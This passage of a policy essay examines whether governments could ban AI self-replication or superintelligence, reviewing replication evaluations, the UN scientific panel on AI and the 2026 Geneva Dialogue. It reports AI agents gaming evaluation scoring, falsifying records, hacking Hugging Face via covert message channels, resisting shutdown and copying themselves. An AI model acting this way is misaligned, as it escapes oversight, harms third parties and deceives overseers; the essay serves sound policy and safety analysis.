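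Drafters would also have to define a copy. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai require a copy to run separately, have the same functions as the original and keep running if the original stops. This strict definition excludes an agent that only calls a closed model over the internet, because the original and the copy both stop when the company switches off its server.

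Some agents, however, could spread in a looser sense, without copying a model's weights. The post *Personality self-replicators* describes agents, such as those built with the OpenClaw software, whose character and instructions are stored in text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy those files to a new computer and keep using the same model remotely. A rule against copying weights would not cover this, and a rule broad enough to cover it might also apply to anyone whose software backs up its settings.

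### The evidence up to 2025

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. In typical tasks, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider. On the 11 evaluations that AISI tracked over time, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

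In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at getting money and computing resources but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, shows a similar split in RepliBench results for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. It also saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

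The Fudan researchers drew a much more alarming conclusion. According to a summary of *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, they reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could already copy themselves. Pan and colleagues then extended the work to 32 models, with ten trials each. They connected each model to software that let it issue commands and plan several steps ahead, then told it to replicate without explaining how. A trial succeeded if a working copy of both the model and its software was running on the target machine at the end. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

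The set-up removed most of the obstacles that a real replicator would face. The researchers asked the models to copy themselves, so the main result measures ability and is weak evidence of whether a model would try it unprompted. The model could reach the target machine, and both machines were containers (lightweight virtual computers) on a single server. The model did not have to find a victim, pay for anything or hide from a defender. All 32 models had openly published weights, so none had to steal its own from a company. With ten trials, a 10% success rate means one success.

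Pan and colleagues also ran scenarios closer to what people fear. In one, a model working on an unrelated task came across evidence that people intended to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so. This result is more worrying than the main one, although the researchers designed the scenario to provoke the copying.

I think the most useful finding for treaty drafters is the disagreement itself.

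OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the replication process and judged the risk low. Pan and colleagues found full replication in models that ranked below those companies' systems on public leaderboards. They attribute much of the difference in results to the software around the model. Two competent inspectors enforcing a rule against building models that can replicate could therefore test the same model with different software and reach opposite verdicts.

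### The tests of 2026

One of the main simplifications in earlier tests of self-replication was that models did not have to break into the target computer first. The research group Palisade added that step in May 2026, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). According to *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, a news summary of the work, each model had to find a weakness, get in, transfer the files for a working copy and start it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% each. Another summary, *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast*, reports that the best success rate a year earlier was 6%.

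Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore shows that they can break into a computer and set up an AI system there, but it is not self-replication under the Fudan definition, whereas Qwen's 33% is. The researchers also planted the security flaws, so the figures do not show how often a model would get into a well-defended computer.

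Anthropic published the newest tests on 12 October. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a model could spread across cheap household electronics in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, reaching all eight simulated devices in four of five trials (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The researchers had left the devices' connections without a password and describe the result as an upper bound.

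A replicator of this kind would be slow. On 15 networked television boxes costing about $55 each, a model with 26 billion parameters produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. They say that no complete replicator exists yet, but they expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at the historical rate, with working replicators possible soon after.

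A ban on building systems able to replicate would therefore cover existing systems if laboratory success were the test. Companies have already built such systems and published the weights of several. If the test were success in the real world, inspectors could confirm a breach only by letting a model try to replicate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to break into test software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road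 ahead* (2026).

The agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few refused to take part.

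The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security team did not connect the events until 20 July, a week after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

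The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission and attack computers unrelated to their task, but it was not a case of autonomous replication. Neither OpenAI nor METR's main findings mention an agent that copied its own weights or started a copy of itself elsewhere. The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents, which then discovered the messages. When many of those runs ended on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Self-copying agents running on outside computers would not have depended on OpenAI's schedule.

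The agents showed some of the abilities that replication requires. They took control of outside computers and kept access to one of them for later attacks. OpenAI has since tightened access to its model weights, the component the agents would still have needed.

A treaty against replication would not have applied to the most serious public incident of its kind unless it also covered unauthorised access to other computers. The rule against failing to prevent replication comes closest to covering it, because weak isolation and absent monitoring could also let a replicating AI escape. But the incident shows how hard it would be to prove a breach. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed better ones.

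### Is this limit easier to agree on?

People often assume that governments could agree to limit replication more easily than to ban superintelligence. Their shared interest is clearer, because superintelligence could bring enormous economic and military gains to whoever controls it, while an AI that spreads beyond anyone's control offers no comparable benefit. A replication ban would also cost companies little, since they do not sell systems that escape. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks treated autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

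That shared interest is weaker when a government deliberately releases the system. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, copied itself from computer to computer. A state with similar plans might want an AI version that can adapt to unfamiliar systems. It could condemn accidental escapes while resisting any rule that bound its own intelligence agencies.

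Replication is also easier to observe than superintelligence. Investigators who find a model running on a stranger's computer have concrete evidence and do not need to agree on a scale of intelligence. But they may not find it, and working out who started it could be harder still. The ability to replicate is less visible than replication itself, because a model might hide it in tests. AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform in tests when told to, although it found no sign of them doing so unprompted in more than 2,700 transcripts.

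Ordinary software makes autonomous replication harder to define. Computer worms have copied themselves without permission for decades, and cloud services routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises. An AI agent with general permission to manage a company's servers might start another copy of itself for the same reason. Whether that copy counts as authorised depends on how specific the permission must be. Requiring a person to approve every copy would disrupt normal business, but accepting general permission would let a company approve almost anything in advance.

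Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle to a strong rule. In tests of hacking ability in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four or five months earlier, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the newest jumps in ability. Safeguards do not solve the problem, because users who run such a model on their own computers can get around them, as the US standards agency NIST noted in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. Limits on closed models alone would therefore delay the spread of such abilities by a few months. Limits on publishing weights would work for longer, but they would most affect the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models and the many countries that rely on free models because they cannot build their own.

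Governments could probably agree to condemn the deliberate release of self-spreading AI by private actors, since most would want to prosecute it anyway. A ban on AI that is able to spread itself would be much harder to agree on because, like a ban on superintelligence, it would restrict valuable general-purpose systems on the basis of disputed tests.

### Copies that can run in any country

The case for including every state is stronger for replication than for superintelligence. The few countries that make or host the chips for frontier training could in principle control most of that training, but a replicating system could run on much less powerful machines anywhere with an internet connection. *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast* reports that in Palisade's tests, an agent running on Qwen moved through computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, leaving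 a working copy in each and taking about 50 minutes per step.

A population of self-replicating AI copies would have no single off switch, and each government can order the removal of copies only on its own territory. Copies that survive in one country can spread back to the others. Suppose that the number of copies doubles every three days and that most governments, acting together, remove 99% of them. The remaining 1% would restore the original number in fewer than seven doublings, or about 20 days. One state that cannot or will not act could therefore undo the work of all the others. On this argument, the duty to act has to apply to every state. A group of AI powers cannot impose it on states that never joined, whereas the General Assembly already includes them all.

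The best reply to the case for universal membership is that it assumes copies can return to a country that has removed them. A government that fixes security weaknesses while it removes the copies protects its own territory, whatever its neighbours do. Anthropic recommends this kind of defence and expects replicators to spread slowly and depend on poorly secured devices, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). If defences reduce the average number of lasting copies each copy makes to below one, the population shrinks even if some states do nothing. Universal membership would not guarantee universal action either, because a state that ratifies a treaty but has nobody able to find copies on its networks is as good a refuge as one that stayed out. Such a state needs technical help, which other countries' security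 teams could provide without a treaty.

This reply weakens the argument considerably but does not defeat it. Household devices are often badly secured, and a replicator that can work out unfamiliar devices might find new weaknesses faster than governments could fix the old ones. Cooperation from nearly every state would then matter a great deal. States could cooperate without all writing the rule together, since a small group could draft a treaty and open it to everyone, or the Security Council could require all states to pass the necessary laws, as it did in Resolution 1540. Negotiations under the Assembly would add a say for the governments expected to do the cleaning up, including over who pays for it.

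## The UN scientific panel on AI

A ban on superintelligence or autonomous replication needs somebody to judge how close AI systems are to the banned ability. Within the UN, the Panel is the obvious candidate. Its 40 members took office in February 2026. They published a general report in July and, in September, a shorter brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

### The members and the vote on them

Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have more than one member, with two each. The American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and the Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang. The co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua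 Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Because members serve as individuals, Kumar and Palmer can endorse a finding that the US government rejects, and Song and Wang can endorse one that the Chinese government rejects. This makes it easier for the Panel to agree, but its agreement does not commit any government.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies, Russia and China voted in favour, according to Newsday.

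The US delegate objected to the Panel itself rather than to anyone on the list. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The US would presumably object more strongly to a UN ban on superintelligence.

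Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member. The Ukrainian delegate said this member had close links to Russian state institutions and helped run a state-owned bank. China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a core issue. The British delegate asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

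### The Preliminary Report on AI capabilities

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. The members wrote it in about a month and a half, and its figures stop in May, as Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing that day.

The Panel found that progress in AI had not slowed and might be speeding up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines about 40 such tests, has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before then. The Panel also used METR's measure of the length of software tasks that an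 AI agent can finish alone, based on the time a human expert would need. That length has been doubling every four to seven months.

The Panel explains the limits of testing AI models. Models may have memorised published answers, and many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Developers design most safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". An inspector enforcing a limit on what models can do would face all these problems.

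The Panel comes closest to discussing superintelligence in a passage on AI that helps to build better AI. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to accelerate progress. The Panel adds that this makes losing control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control. Its evidence on AI's research ability is more mixed. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on those of eight hours. The Panel describes such results as a lower bound, because models had improved since the tests.

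### What it found on control, shutdown and replication

According to the Panel, there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and evidence is growing that some already do. It also found that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems and that the risk grows as people give agents more freedom. It reasons that oversight depends on tests, which a model could defeat by pretending to share its developers' aims, hiding its own plans or recognising when it is being tested.

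The Panel also reported that AI systems in laboratories had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. This is one of its most alarming findings, but it gives little evidence for it. It cites a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, and does not describe an experiment, name a model or give a rate. Its main passage on loss of control has no citation, although a later sentence on the lack of control methods has one. Stronger evidence may well exist, but a sceptical government would have to look for it elsewhere.

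The main text has no finding on autonomous replication and mentions superintelligence only in a list of terms for AI. A government proposing a limit on either could therefore cite the Panel on the general danger of losing control, but not for a judgement that models can copy themselves or that superintelligence is near.

It is also hard to tell how confident the Panel is, because it does not grade its findings with labels such as "high confidence", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. According to its disclaimer, the report is a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, but at the launch Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". If the disclaimer is right, readers cannot know whether all 40 members accept the passage on loss of control or only most of them.

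The Panel's mandate includes recording disagreements, and it does this best on economics. It reports forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything. It gives no comparable account of how researchers disagree about control. Bengio partly filled this gap at the launch. He said some researchers think progress has plateaued, though he saw no evidence of that. He also said some people at AI companies think AI could be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years. He called himself agnostic.

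The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it came close in one sentence, where it wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to keep up with AI agents so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". The Panel was discussing who should answer for the actions of AI agents and did not say that any kind of system should be illegal, though campaigners could quote the sentence in support of a ban on superintelligence.

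### The September warning

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly, the Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines the Hugging Face break-in as one possible route to loss of control, drawing on statements by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research.

Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three came together in a real system in the summer of 2026. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded more broadly that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It argued that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break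 safety instructions and conceal what they have done, and that safeguards designed today might fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

"Unravelling" is a strong word for a brief that does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. The Panel did not find that uncertainty reassuring. It found that stopping this incident did not show that people would keep control of more capable agents. The day after the brief appeared, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) carried an AFP report on the Panel's warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI.

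Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had misread the incident. They said it had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, corporate liability. The Panel did identify the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it called the agents' misaligned goals the more serious concern.

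This disagreement affects which limit makes sense. If carelessness explains the break-in, governments could respond with liability and a duty to prevent escapes, without banning any kind of system. If ordinary training produces agents with such goals, better isolation only delays further escapes, and the case for limiting the systems themselves is stronger. The records support part of each account. OpenAI's weak isolation and lack of monitoring let the agents get out, but no human directed the individual steps of the attack.

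### What the Panel could contribute to a prohibition

Definitions are probably the easiest contribution for the Panel to make. The September brief defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Treaty drafters could start from that wording, which has the advantage that no government wrote it, but they would still have to specify how reliable control must be. The Panel could also define "superintelligence", which now has two meanings in Washington, and "autonomous replication", where researchers disagree on what counts as a copy.

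The Panel could also report that AI has reached a threshold. Suppose a treaty required governments to restrict the publication of model weights once a freely available model had spread across the internet without human help. The Panel would state only whether that had happened, and the treaty would set the consequences. The Panel would still be obeying the ban on prescribing policy, but its finding would trigger legal obligations, so companies and governments that stood to lose would have strong reason to pressure its members. Bengio raised the same concern in defending the separation of science from policy, arguing that the Panel's work would become politicised if it made recommendations.

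Its reports also make it harder for governments to plead ignorance. UN News' *‘The science is here’* quotes Guterres as saying at the July launch, "We can no longer say we did not know." A negotiator who denied that control was an unsolved problem would be contradicting a body with two American and two Chinese members. The disclaimer weakens this effect, because any member could say they never endorsed the sentence in question. A government that rejects the Panel's right to exist, as the United States does, can also ignore its findings without disputing the science.

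### What it cannot do

The Panel cannot inspect companies or demand their records. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet about the break-in, the Panel would have had no power to find out what had happened. Its evidence is therefore likely to be weakest for incidents that companies hide, which are the ones that anyone enforcing a prohibition would most need to detect.

The Panel cannot recommend a ban or an inspectorate either. At the July briefing, a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. The question came after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June. The government lifted the restrictions only on 30 June, according to Abdulla (2026), in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role. The Panel instead describes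 options. Its September brief reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and left the choice to governments.

### Government approval and the climate panel

UN advisers who called for a scientific group on AI in 2024 took the IPCC as their model, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and leave out any sentence they cannot agree on. The AI Panel's findings, by contrast, need no approval from governments or the UN.

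Bengio said that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Line-by-line approval would have let American or Chinese delegates block the sentences on loss of control. It would also have taken time the members did not have.

The Panel's independence prevents governments from weakening its findings, but it also leaves them free to disown those findings. This is a serious drawback for a prohibition that depends on the developer states. Governments find it hard to dispute a sentence they have approved, so a softer statement with their approval may be more useful in treaty talks than a sharper one without it. The General Assembly could reduce the problem by formally endorsing particular findings in a resolution, which would not require changing how the Panel writes its reports.

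A reporter at the July briefing said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science, that this approach had not worked, and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. She asked whether the AI Panel should be able to do the same. Bengio answered that the UN had created the Dialogue for policy and that scientists could still speak out elsewhere. His answer assumes that the Dialogue will take up the policy questions the Panel leaves open.

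### Annual reports and fast-moving systems

The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. According to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report is expected to inform the second Dialogue in May of that year. A yearly report is fast compared with the IPCC, which takes about six years to complete a full assessment, but slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that an agent can finish doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold between annual reports (2^(12/7)). If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold (2^(12/4)).

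The July report's data stop in May 2026, but the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in took place between May and July. The panel's members were writing about laboratory results while the most important real-world evidence on loss of control was accumulating.

Thematic briefs are the best remedy available, and the resolution does not limit how many the Panel may issue. The Panel published the September brief ten weeks after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. That is quick enough to inform negotiations, but far too slow to respond to a model that is already copying itself. A treaty would need some other body to raise an alarm within hours.

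The Panel calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. Faster reports would reduce this problem but not solve it, because governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to ban something nobody has built, and the Panel cannot decide that for them.

### The International AI Safety Report

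Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an older assessment that grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes an interim version, which was followed by a full edition in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. The latest edition is from February 2026, the same month the Assembly appointed the Panel.

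The safety report deals mainly with the risks of general-purpose AI. The Panel covers more, including health, education, farming, jobs, languages and children's rights. It also has a mandate from the whole Assembly, while a smaller group of governments backs the safety report. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have commented on drafts of the safety report, so its writers have some contact with the people who build frontier systems.

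The Panel borrows heavily from the older work, citing the 2026 safety report for the "evidence dilemma", the reliance on developers' goodwill and the weakness of current rules. Agreement between the Panel and that report is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams. The Panel mainly adds a wider audience, since it presents the science to every UN member through a body that the Assembly created.

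The safety report is more useful on replication than the Panel's report. It covered test results in February, while the Panel's report, published five months later, included none. A government that wanted the UN to consider a limit on replication could ask the Panel for a thematic brief, and the members could start from the evidence Bengio's other team has already collected. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

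### Whether the co-chairs weaken its neutrality

Ressa announced the Global Call, and Bengio publicly supports red lines. An opponent of red lines could reasonably ask whether two people who had already reached a conclusion should lead the assessment of the evidence. Neither hides the connection, and Bengio told reporters in July that they were both active in policy discussions outside the Panel.

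The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has given some specific grounds for concern. In its launch release, Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The Panel found in its report that current trends "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it did not judge how much risk is too much. At the briefing, Ressa said she was answering one question partly as co-chair and partly as herself. The Panel's choice of subjects is also a concern. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing rules among the topics for coming briefs, but the first brief it published was on loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in, which became known only after the July report, is enough to explain that choice, but Tucker and colleagues still asked why the Panel had picked this incident over others.

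Bengio replies that facts and preferences are different, and that scientists can keep them apart by working on them in separate places. Climate scientists also campaign without giving up research. The co-chairs write with 38 other members, who include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and come from countries with very different interests in AI. Ressa said that reaching agreement pushed the text towards the centre, because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. The text supports her account, since a report written to promote the Global Call would hardly have left out replication, one of the Call's ten examples.

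The Panel has also drawn suspicion over money. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties would not necessarily favour a ban, because investors in AI companies would lose a great deal if governments stopped the companies' most ambitious work.

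The findings on control are cautious enough that the co-chairs' views give little reason to doubt them. Those views do more damage to the Panel's influence on governments that do not want limits, because such governments need only a plausible reason to dismiss it. Publishing the rules that Britain asked for in February, along with any dissenting views, would make the Panel harder to dismiss. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their four main criticisms.

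## The Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Speakers mentioned red lines several times, but almost everyone who used the phrase meant limits on how people use AI. Very few people spoke about losing control of AI systems, and most of those who did were not speaking for governments.

### Preparation and attendance

The Assembly's president appointed two ambassadors to run the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Their six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant, Aneja and Gupta report.

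Tammsaar hoped the meeting would spark AI's "San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He seems to have meant the 1945 conference where governments spent two months negotiating a treaty, the UN Charter. The Dialogue lasted two days and had no text to negotiate.

The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
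- "AI divides", meaning gaps between countries in access, skills and infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, including transparency, accountability and human oversight.

A limit on superintelligence or replication would fit best under the third theme, but that theme's subtitle, "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", steered speakers towards how national rules fit together rather than what they should forbid.

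Delegations from 163 countries attended, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were taking part, but at least 30 UN members sent no delegation.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She said that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough to work for AI security, because companies know where AI development stands and where it is heading, and governments do not. Campaigners for red lines often cite the same gap in knowledge as a reason to give governments the power to inspect companies. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or peripheral to it. It did take part, so "peripheral" is the fairer description.

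China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Uruguay also spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, according to the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

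### The red lines Guterres meant

Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities in his opening speech. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* shows that his red lines concerned human rights. He said that AI must never strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer".

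These limits cover how AI is used, so they would apply to a simple program that scores prisoners for parole as much as to a frontier model. A company could build superintelligence without breaking them, as long as judges, doctors and police officers still made the final decisions.

Guterres treated frontier systems as a safety issue and asked for common baselines and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A baseline allows any system that meets its conditions. Common verification methods would still help a later ban, because inspectors would need them too.

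Guterres came closest to the campaigners' concern when he said that institutions were not ready for "machines that decide" and that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". He did not say which lines. In the same speech he did call for a specific prohibition, saying that international law must ban weapons that select and kill people without human control, although he acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI.

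Guterres's most precise rules were in a proposed AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would not let their AI generate sexual images of children, and any system that children can use would need child-specific safety tests and independent oversight before its release. The pledge specifies who must act and what they must not do, as a treaty on superintelligence would also have to. But it is a pledge for companies to make, and he did not propose a penalty for breaking it.

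### What civil society groups asked for

Many civil society groups also wanted red lines, and they too based them mainly on human rights. After the meeting, five coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples were:

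- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI that enables lethal force
- AI that makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

The last example comes closest to a limit on what a system can do. The coalitions said their list was not exhaustive, so supporters of a ban on superintelligence or replication could ask to add such a ban.

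The coalitions' legal test would make that harder. They would ask whether a use or design choice has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Courts commonly apply this test to an interference with someone's rights, such as police scanning faces in a crowd. A superintelligent model still in a laboratory has not yet interfered with anyone's rights. Campaigners could answer that the right to life obliges states to guard against foreseeable threats, but they would then have to show that the threat is foreseeable, which is disputed. The coalitions also asked for a "precautionary approach" to developing AI, which would help the campaigners because it allows governments to act before the evidence is complete.

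A regional position paper for Latin America and the Caribbean, published by Globethics (2026), called for binding international instruments and for red lines on systems incompatible with human rights, "with no exception for purpose or actor". Read literally, that wording would include armed forces, which the Dialogue's mandate leaves out.

The day after the Dialogue, 180 people, only 19 of whom represented governments, met at the UN's Geneva headquarters to discuss what should follow. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants in one session pressed for agreed red lines and for obligations on developers to keep their systems controllable. Such an obligation could apply to both self-copying and superintelligent systems without requiring a definition of intelligence. Participants in another session said that red lines should cover the "characteristics"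 of AI as well as its uses, and that policymakers should not wait for scientific consensus.

### Who spoke about losing control

Bengio warned the opening session that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them, Johnson reported. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the fullest discussion of loss of control on the second afternoon. According to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of that afternoon's sessions, he said that leading companies are using their own AI to speed up AI development, which gives machines more autonomy and makes them harder to control. He added that the companies' leaders say they would like to slow down but cannot because of commercial and geopolitical pressure. He wanted international cooperation to counter that pressure so that development proceeds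 at a safe pace.

Tallinn did not ask the governments in the room for a prohibition, which made his request milder than the Statement on Superintelligence that his institute had organised.

A few governments wanted stronger rules. Austria's state secretary said voluntary guidelines were not enough and called for a binding global framework, but described it as a framework for the use of AI. Bahrain's minister said his country was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty initiative, but he did not propose a treaty. Romania's delegate wanted human judgement to "remain sovereign" where AI's destructive potential is greatest. He welcomed the direct talks between the leading AI powers and hoped they would deepen, which suggests he did not expect the UN to settle the matter alone.

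### The Co-Chairs' Summary

López and Tammsaar later published a summary of the two days. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four "areas of emerging convergence" they observed:

1. AI holds great promise and has wide-ranging implications. Its opportunities have to be weighed against its risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
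3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive platform for bringing them together.

None of the four areas mentions red lines, human control or loss of control. The word "safety" is also absent, although safe AI was one of the meeting's four themes. That theme seems to correspond to the fourth area, where the co-chairs kept the idea of interoperable approaches but not the word "safe". In the first area, risks appear only as something to weigh against opportunities, whereas a red line forbids something whatever its benefits.

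Tammsaar had been blunter in his closing speech, calling the Panel's message sobering because AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to verify and govern them. He reported that the safety discussions had covered a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. Neither he nor the people who reported back from the four thematic sessions mentioned a ban on any kind of AI.

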